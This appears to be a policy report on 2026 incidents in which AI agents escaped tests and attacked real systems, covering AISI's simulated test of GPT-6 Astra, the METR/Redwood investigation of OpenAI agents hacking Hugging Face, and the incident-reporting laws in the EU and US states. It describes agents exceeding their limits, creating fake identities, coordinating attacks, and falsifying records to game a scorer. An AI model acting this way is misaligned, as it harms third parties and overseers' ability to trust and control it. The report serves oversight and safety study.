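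A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual to pass, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so its suspicion can bias the result in either direction. In the Irregular incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real companies. An evaluator who sees an agent misbehave in an obviously artificial test therefore can't dismiss the result, because the agent might also mistake a real system for a test.

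### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra illustrates most of these problems. After agents attacked real open-source software in July, AISI tested whether Astra would do the same. It used a tool called Petri to have a second language model simulate everything around the agent. When Astra entered a command, the second model wrote a plausible response, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

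AISI gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers and counted how often Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people use.

Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive the simulated developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but AISI ran it on a smaller set of tests, so that result is weaker evidence than it appears.

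OpenAI's system card, published earlier in September, contains other results from AISI's evaluation. Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs (12%, 95% interval about 9% to 15%) when the instructions did not mention the internet. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%, 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%). The difference between 12% and 29.2% is a good reason not to treat either figure as Astra's natural failure rate.

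The test's most useful finding is that clearer limits in the instructions cut failures by a factor of about 30 for the same model in the same scenario. Operators should therefore spell out what an agent may not do, which AISI had failed to do in July. But they shouldn't rely on instructions alone, because a failure rate of 1 in 250 is high for an agent that runs thousands of times.

Astra often identified the limits of its task. It considered the task's scope in every run in a subset chosen because those runs were more likely to go wrong. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, it sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

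Astra also tried to ask the user for permission 81% of the time, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after recognising that the reply was probably automated. An operator who wants an agent to ask first therefore needs to make sure that a person answers or that the automatic reply clearly refuses permission.

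These results would be much weaker evidence of how Astra behaves on real systems if it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that it was in a simulation. Astra often considered that possibility, and it sometimes spotted real errors in its simulated surroundings. A difference in how often Astra and Sol recognised the simulation could also explain part of the gap between them. AISI names this problem as the main limitation of its results, and reasonably concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

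OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking challenges with a tempting but forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. Both rankings can be correct, because Astra may have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone but not strangers' software. OpenAI accepted in an update to the system card that Astra's clean result did not prove it would respect every limit in real use.

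Neither test measures how often Astra would fail in ordinary work. To estimate that, an evaluator would have to multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, then add the results. For example, if 1 in 10,000 real tasks resembled AISI's scenario, a 29.2% failure rate would add about one failure in every 34,000 tasks. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and an evaluator would need records of what agents actually do to improve on it.

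Even a perfect estimate of this kind would cover only failures that somebody thought to test for. AISI designed its scenario around attacks that had already happened, and it calls finding new kinds of failure in advance an urgent and unsolved problem.

### Which claims a test can support

The table assumes that the evaluator kept full records and described the test conditions accurately.

| Claim | Does a red-team test support it? | Reason |
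|---|---|---|
| The agent can break its limits in this way | Yes | One confirmed failure is enough |
| This sandbox or network does not reliably hold this model | Yes, if the model gets through | The result applies to the configuration tested, including any faults in it |
| Clearer instructions reduce failures in this scenario | Yes | AISI saw 60 failures in 499 runs without them and 2 in 500 with them |
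| The failure rate under these test conditions is below 1% | Yes, after about 300 clean and independent runs | The rule of three |
| One model is better behaved than another in general | Weakly | AISI's and OpenAI's tests ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders |
| The agent would behave the same way on real systems | Weakly | It may recognise the test |
| The next version will behave like this one | Weakly | Training can improve one behaviour and worsen another |
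| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Weakly | The testers may not have drawn it out |
| Customers will see failures at the rate in the test | No, if testers chose unusually hard tasks or switched safeguards off | The test conditions differ from ordinary use |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 everyday tasks will go wrong | No, unless the test has about 300,000 clean and independent runs on realistic tasks | A smaller test could easily miss a rate this low |
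| None of the developer's agents has ever left its sandbox | No | An evaluator would have to search the developer's records |
| The agent will never break its limits | No | No number of clean runs can prove this |

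## How is an agent incident investigated, and by whom?

An investigation has to explain why an agent failed on a particular occasion. In 2026, the organisations that had run the agents did most of this work. OpenAI and AISI each investigated their own tests. Anthropic and Irregular jointly reviewed the first cases at Irregular, and Irregular also started its own investigation. Hugging Face, which was attacked, reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its side, according to TechSpot.

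The organisations that ran the agents had the records and understood the systems, but they were also examining their own mistakes. Outsiders have published a detailed investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days as part of that investigation.

### Three kinds of cause

Aviation has a standard scheme for classifying human error at four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, supervision, and the wider organisation. Ezell and colleagues apply this idea of a chain of causes to AI agents and sort the causes into three groups.

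System factors, which include the training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors are specific to one task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too many permissions or a misleading web page.

Cognitive errors are the faults in how the agent handled the task, and they come closest to the incident itself. Ezell and colleagues distinguish four, and a purchasing agent that orders chairs when asked only for their price could have made any of them:

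- **Observation:** the agent overlooked a line telling it not to buy anything.
- **Understanding:** it read the request for a price as a request to order.
- **Decision-making:** it understood that the manager wanted only a price, but ordered because the offer was about to end.
- **Action:** it tried to save the basket for later and pressed the order button instead.

These labels describe visible behaviour, and investigators can use them without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does. They are useful because each error may need a different repair. A clearer request would help with the second error but probably not with the third.

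| Group | Evidence that helps most |
|---|---|
| System factors | Documentation of the model and its training; a log of changes between versions; records from each part of the scaffolding |
| Contextual factors | The user's request; the web pages and files the agent read; each tool's version, permissions, errors and state before and after use |
| Cognitive errors | The agent's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

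The reasoning and actions can also help investigators identify system and contextual factors, although written reasoning doesn't always match what drove the model's behaviour.

Ezell and colleagues want the first incident report to name the exact model version and the agent's tools, and to include logs with private details removed. Developers would keep the complete logs and training records for investigators who ask for them. Investigators may also need to rerun the same version in the same environment to test an explanation.

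Unlike the aviation scheme, the framework has no separate group for supervision. An investigator could use the three groups to explain everything OpenAI's agents did and still not ask why nobody stopped the test after the June alert.

### What to record

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an agent incident should contain. They designed the list for attacks on agents, but say that the part describing the agent could also be used for incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in which the agent was the source.

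Several items in a report would compare what the agent was able to do with what it did: the autonomy its designers allowed with the autonomy it exercised, the tools it had with those it used, and the planned set of agents with the set that ran. In the chair case, this comparison would quickly show whether the agent had paid with its own card or used a colleague's password.

The list also covers everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, all messages between agents, and the chain of delegation, which shows who gave the agent its task and whose permissions it was using. Investigators needed this kind of information for the Hugging Face attack because many agents were working on tasks that other agents had given them.

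The scheme is preliminary. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory and how to protect the personal data and trade secrets that such full records would contain.

They also doubt that developers keep logs for long enough. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum, which may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack. The same problem can arise without an attacker. Anthropic's fourth case at Irregular dates from January, but the company did not find it until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic would have missed the case if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

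### METR's questions for investigators

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, METR published a list of questions that an outside investigation should answer. The Decoder summarises them in two groups.

The first group of questions covers what the agents did: which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how their reasoning changed during the incident. Investigators should also establish whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether copies of a model worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

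The second group of questions is about the origin of the behaviour. Did particular training runs reinforce it? Did it appear suddenly? Would the developer's planned fix deal with the cause?

Investigators can answer most of the first group of questions from logs. But they have to run the model in new situations to find out whether an agent would have gone further, and they need the training data to trace the behaviour to its training. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

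The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating whether a model caused harm by mistake, because it lacked some ability, or intentionally. The post argues that good evidence of intent would matter most when the right response is expensive and people resist it. A developer might fix a mistake with better instructions, but a model that understood its instructions and ignored them could ignore them again.

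### The attempted code insertion in AISI's tests

In July an agent in AISI's tests tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The published facts are enough to apply the framework but not to determine the cause.

The contextual factors are the clearest. They include the open internet connection, the faulty prompt in some runs and the lack of any instruction not to deceive people.

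AISI had asked for the misuse classifiers to be off, which is one known system factor. Training that rewarded the model for persisting at any cost may be another, but investigators would need Anthropic's training records to check.

The cognitive error is harder to identify. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It had evidently noticed the objection and understood that it threatened the plan, which suggests a failure of decision-making. But if the agent believed that the maintainers were part of the simulation, it failed first in understanding. Its written reasoning might help investigators tell which error occurred.

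The evidence for this case is split between two organisations. AISI has the prompts, the network logs and the transcripts, and Anthropic has the records of how it trained the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. Wijk and colleagues value that use at about $400,000.

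The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did different copies of the models work together, and how?
7. Did the ExploitGym test itself contribute to the behaviour?

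The first six resemble questions on METR's July list. OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The original plan allowed two days on site. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. Late on the last day, they got the full contents of the message board the agents had used. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

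On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI kept the existing set because assembling more would take a lot of time, but it invited them back for two days. They then warned that the roughly 285 transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and put the share at about 30%.

For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent writing each one. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

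The larger set changed the findings. Wijk and colleagues learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own records, and they could not reconstruct the agents' large joint projects until then. If the work had ended after the planned two days, the public would not have heard about the falsified records from this investigation.

### What the investigators found

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, and roughly 95% of those ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

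The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find records that would show how the scorer worked in ExploitGym, the test they were taking. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the required way. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject such answers.

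According to the investigators, OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could probably have passed with the answers they already had.

The agents were well organised, though they also had conflicts. One became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, directly or through others. Some agents recruited others for experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks, on the grounds that the results would help everyone.

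More than 90% of the 533 agents on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they expected it to help the shared project and tended to help their peers. One researcher pointed out that these agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigators were not allowed to pursue that explanation.

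At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records. All the examples the investigators noticed were small and obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about falsification, they focused on the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people.

Agents often tried to get past automated security checks, and some gave malicious uploads to Hugging Face harmless-looking descriptions. Some later accounts went beyond this evidence. Common Dreams, citing a Guardian article by two authors at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers.

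### What the investigation left open

The seven questions cover the context of the attack and the agents' reasoning, but barely cover system factors. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things. They also excluded the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

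OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking away a model that had just taken part in a break-in was sensible, but it prevented experiments to show how the model behaves in similar situations.

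The three investigators could not read all the evidence themselves. They had the full set for only two days, so each would have had to read more than 200 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

Sol made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The federal guidance published in October recommends cross-checking with a different family of models, which would have reduced this risk.

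Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the investigators could not rule out that the records had been falsified in subtler ways than they had found. In October, METR argued in its *Updates* that tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure, because agents have started to cover up evidence.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model.

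### Whether the investigation was independent

flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a critical blog post, compares METR's position to that of a Boeing lobbyist wearing the badge of the US air-accident investigator. It argues that "Depth granted by the party under examination is depth on loan." On this view, OpenAI's control over access rules out real independence, however honest the investigators are.

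Wijk and colleagues reply in their report that OpenAI was very forthcoming. Nine researchers spoke to them in some depth, and OpenAI supplied more data when asked and invited them back after they criticised its datasets. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

However, they also admit that their wish not to put developers off future investigations affected their judgement calls.

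Comparing the investigators to a lobbyist is unfair, because they took no fee, contradicted OpenAI's first account of the motive and described the weaknesses of their own work in detail. But the critic is right about access. OpenAI could have ended the investigation when the outsiders had seen 30% of the activity, and nobody could have made it continue. The answers to the seven questions deserve a good deal of trust, but we can't assume from them that the excluded subjects would have raised no concerns.

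### The comparison with air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents in the United States. It is a federal agency, separate from the aviation regulator, and the president nominates its five members. The law allows its investigators to inspect aircraft and company premises, copy records and issue subpoenas, so they don't need the manufacturer's permission.

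The NTSB still depends on industry expertise, because the company that built an aircraft knows it best. Under its "party system", it invites organisations such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union to help collect and check the facts. These parties work under the NTSB's direction and may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings, but the Board decides the probable cause.

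This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, since a manufacturer that may face lawsuits helps gather the evidence, but the agency remains in charge. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company controlled the evidence and the outsiders took part by invitation.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Right to investigate | By agreement with OpenAI | By law |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates; both sides agreed on the questions | The NTSB decides |
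| Evidence | Data that OpenAI chose to supply, some of it on request | Inspection, copying of records and subpoenas |
| The company's part | Supplied data, commented on drafts and removed information | Helps to establish facts under the NTSB's direction |
| Publication | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could remove non-public information | The NTSB publishes the evidence and a final report, within legal limits |

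The legal limits on what the NTSB can publish are a useful model for AI. Congress bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings, but the agency publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. The agency also protects trade secrets, though it can disclose them when public health or safety requires it. An AI incident investigator could treat an agent's written reasoning the same way. Unlike in the OpenAI case, the investigator would decide which parts were relevant.

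Congress has also made cooperation less risky for companies by barring anyone from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, so regulators and companies decide what to change.

The NTSB's timetable would suit AI less well. Its final reports often take a year or more, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. METR and Redwood, by contrast, published their findings four weeks after agreeing on the terms. The NTSB also issues a short preliminary report, usually within about a month. METR's suggestion of a narrow first investigation followed by a deeper one would work similarly.

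### The incidents at Irregular and AISI

METR's next investigation had broader terms. Anthropic announced in September that it had signed an agreement for METR to examine the four incidents at Irregular over eight weeks, with a possible extension. METR could see transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. METR could therefore look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI terms had excluded.

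By 23 November, METR had not listed a report from this work among its updates. This is only weak evidence that METR hadn't published one, because the list also omits the Hugging Face investigation.

The AISI case has moved more slowly. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced an in-depth analysis of both the Irregular and AISI incidents and plans for an independent review by METR. Anthropic's September assessment did not cover AISI's tests, but the company said it still planned to assess the transcripts from them. The agreement with METR that Anthropic announced that month was for the incidents at Irregular.

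### Who could compel an investigation

Congress has come closest to asking the questions that OpenAI's terms excluded. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI to list every incident in which its agents had escaped containment. He also asked how the company had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents posted on public websites over several weeks, and whether it had restricted information for METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions and planned a subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The campaign group Public Citizen had also called for a congressional investigation after reports that OpenAI's agents had compromised a second company's environment.

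Both senators asked about supervision as well as the agents' behaviour. Unlike METR, congressional committees can issue subpoenas. But they choose their subjects politically and have no permanent technical staff to read agent transcripts.

Two bills proposed in July would give the government new powers over AI, though neither appears to create an equivalent of the NTSB. Reuters (2026) reported that the AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. A second bill, from six House members of both parties, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a new position to oversee AI security. Such an audit might find a weak sandbox before an agent escapes, but someone would still have to investigate any escape.

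GovAI, a research organisation, has called for compulsory investigation. A law requiring this would need to make developers keep the model as well as the logs, because investigators can't test how a deleted model behaves. OpenAI encrypted its research model, so an investigator with the legal power to run it might still be able to do so under strict containment.

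## What must be reported by law, to whom and how fast?

Some laws require developers to report AI incidents to an authority, but no law yet requires an outside investigation of one. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already require reporting, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 will from the start of 2027. All four laws' definitions of an incident predate the attack on Hugging Face and probably exclude most of the known incidents of 2026.

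The AI Act appears twice in the table because Article 55 covers AI models and Article 73 covers certain uses of AI.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of the most powerful models |
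| What they report | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The same | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Essentially the same as in California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A state agency |
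| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | In New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
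| What the public gets | No routine publication | No routine publication | A yearly anonymised summary | Nothing before the laws take effect |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Not in practice | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | No |

### The European duties

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, so the law is meant to cover agents like those of 2026.

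The duty to report covers only "serious incidents", so it is narrower than that list suggests. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of the harms in the table, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The firm notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, which industry has widely criticized.

The Code of Practice specifies how many days "without undue delay" allows. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

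According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, these reports must include the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. The signatory must then update the authorities every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documents for at least five years. Signatories must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving their models, and give outsiders a way to report them.

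The Commission has published a template for Article 55 reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Article 73 uses the same definition but applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. The provider must report to a national authority, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains. The deadline is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, explains that this period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has found at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report and complete it later. Before telling the authority, it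 may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

Article 73 has little practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported. Even then, Article 73 would not cover most of the agents in this report, because a coding or purchasing agent does not count as high-risk just because it is an agent.

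### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have started to. They must report "critical safety incidents", and the law recognises four kinds:

- **Theft or tampering:** someone gets unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
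- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that lawmakers deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

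A report to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can be very short. The developer gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain summary, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The shorter 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents.

The public sees almost none of these reports. They are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES sends the governor and the legislature an anonymised summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The statutory text on CounselStack, a legal database, also requires the agency to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

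Large developers have a second duty that could reveal problems earlier. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries are also confidential. They cover only risks the developer has assessed, and testing a model may not count as using it internally.

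New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a reportable incident, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the three definitions as identical. Developers will therefore have no more incidents to report in those two states than in California, though the reports will arrive faster.

### Hugging Face under California's law

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agency later added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

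The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could cover it. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack meets all of that category's conditions.

For this reporting duty to apply, the agents must have deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood Research later partly answered this by finding that agents had falsified records, mainly with the automated scorer in mind. OpenAI runs that scorer, so it is arguably part of the company's monitoring. That makes the case for deception stronger than when Snow spoke, 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published.

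SB 53's exclusion for evaluations is narrow. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking skills. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the wording supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading. The exclusion also applies only to the deception category, so a developer could not rely on it if an agent escaped from a test and injured someone.

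The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass casualties that the law describes. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents did both. The developer would still have to conclude that the attack had made a disaster on that scale materially more likely, and few companies will volunteer that conclusion about their own product.

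Snow's answer was therefore defensible, but the text doesn't settle the question. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, has announced an investigation into the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

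Even if OpenAI had been required to report the attack, the state would have learned little from the report. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so the report would have been due on 4 August. By then, the company had published more than the law requires.

### AISI's tests, the Medicare portal and the visa forms

The other cases fail for different reasons. The table shows how the definitions apply to the facts known so far.

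| Case | EU AI Act | State definition | Words that decide the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Doubtful under the Act's own definition; probably reportable under the Code | Probably not reportable | "Serious harm to property"; "cybersecurity breach"; "catastrophic risk" |
| AISI's tests | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | "Against the frontier developer" |
| Medicare portal | Probably not reportable under the Act; arguable under the Code | Probably not reportable | "Serious and irreversible disruption" |
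| Visa forms | Not reportable | Not reportable | No listed harm and no security breach |

In AISI's tests, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. This is a much clearer case of deception than anything at Hugging Face, but the state laws count only deception of the developer, in this case Anthropic, and the agent deceived strangers on GitHub. AISI has no duty under any of these laws because it tests models and does not develop them, so any report would have had to come from Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models were involved. For the EU, the decisive fact is that the maintainer refused the code and AISI found no resulting harm.

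If he had accepted the code and it had later shut down a hospital's computers and injured a patient, the same conduct by the agent could have become reportable in the EU and California. Under these definitions, the duty to report can therefore depend on how carefully an outsider checks the agent's code.

OpenAI's agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The critical infrastructure part of the EU definition doesn't cover this, because it requires serious and irreversible disruption, and access to information is not disruption. If the agent had copied patients' records, the part about fundamental rights might have applied, because EU law protects personal data as one of those rights. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, but someone would still have to decide whether this breach was serious and whether an incident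 in Australia counts under a European law.

The visa forms are the simplest case. Claude used a public website and did not break into anything or harm anyone. If nobody told it to submit real applications, this may still be a control incident under the October federal guidance, which does not require harm.

### Two disputes about the EU duty

Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident to the EU depends on the definition of a serious incident and on whether the AI Act covers tests.

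Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition. The closest is serious harm to property. According to Taylor Wessing's account of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, relevant factors include the significance of the damaged property and whether the damage is permanent. OpenAI's agents copied private code without destroying it, and Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, so the case for serious property harm is fairly weak. However, the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Those guidelines are not binding, as Fischer and Presta note, but a company that signed the Code has accepted a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

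A more fundamental dispute is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, legal experts therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico disagreed, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

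The wording of Article 55 gives the Commission some support. As KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* points out, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. The exemption also fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that took part in the attack. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that the whole incident was pre-market activity.

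The experts' reading is clearer, because a developer can know in advance whether it is running a test. Under the Commission's reading, the developer would learn that the Act applied only afterwards, from where its agent had gone. Still, the exemption exists to spare research the burdens meant for products, and that reason is much weaker once an agent under test has broken into another company. The Commission's reading seems better for escaped agents, but no court has ruled on it.

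Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI went public one day after it connected its agents to the attack, so its notice met the Code's five-day limit if the limit ran from the day it made that connection. Anthropic identified its first cases by 24 July and published on 30 July, so its notice may have narrowly met or missed the limit, depending on when it contacted the Commission.

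### The EU's inquiry

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

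The Commission did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them on 14 October as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in a speech, also on 14 October, that the AI Office had sent requests, but she did not name the recipients either.

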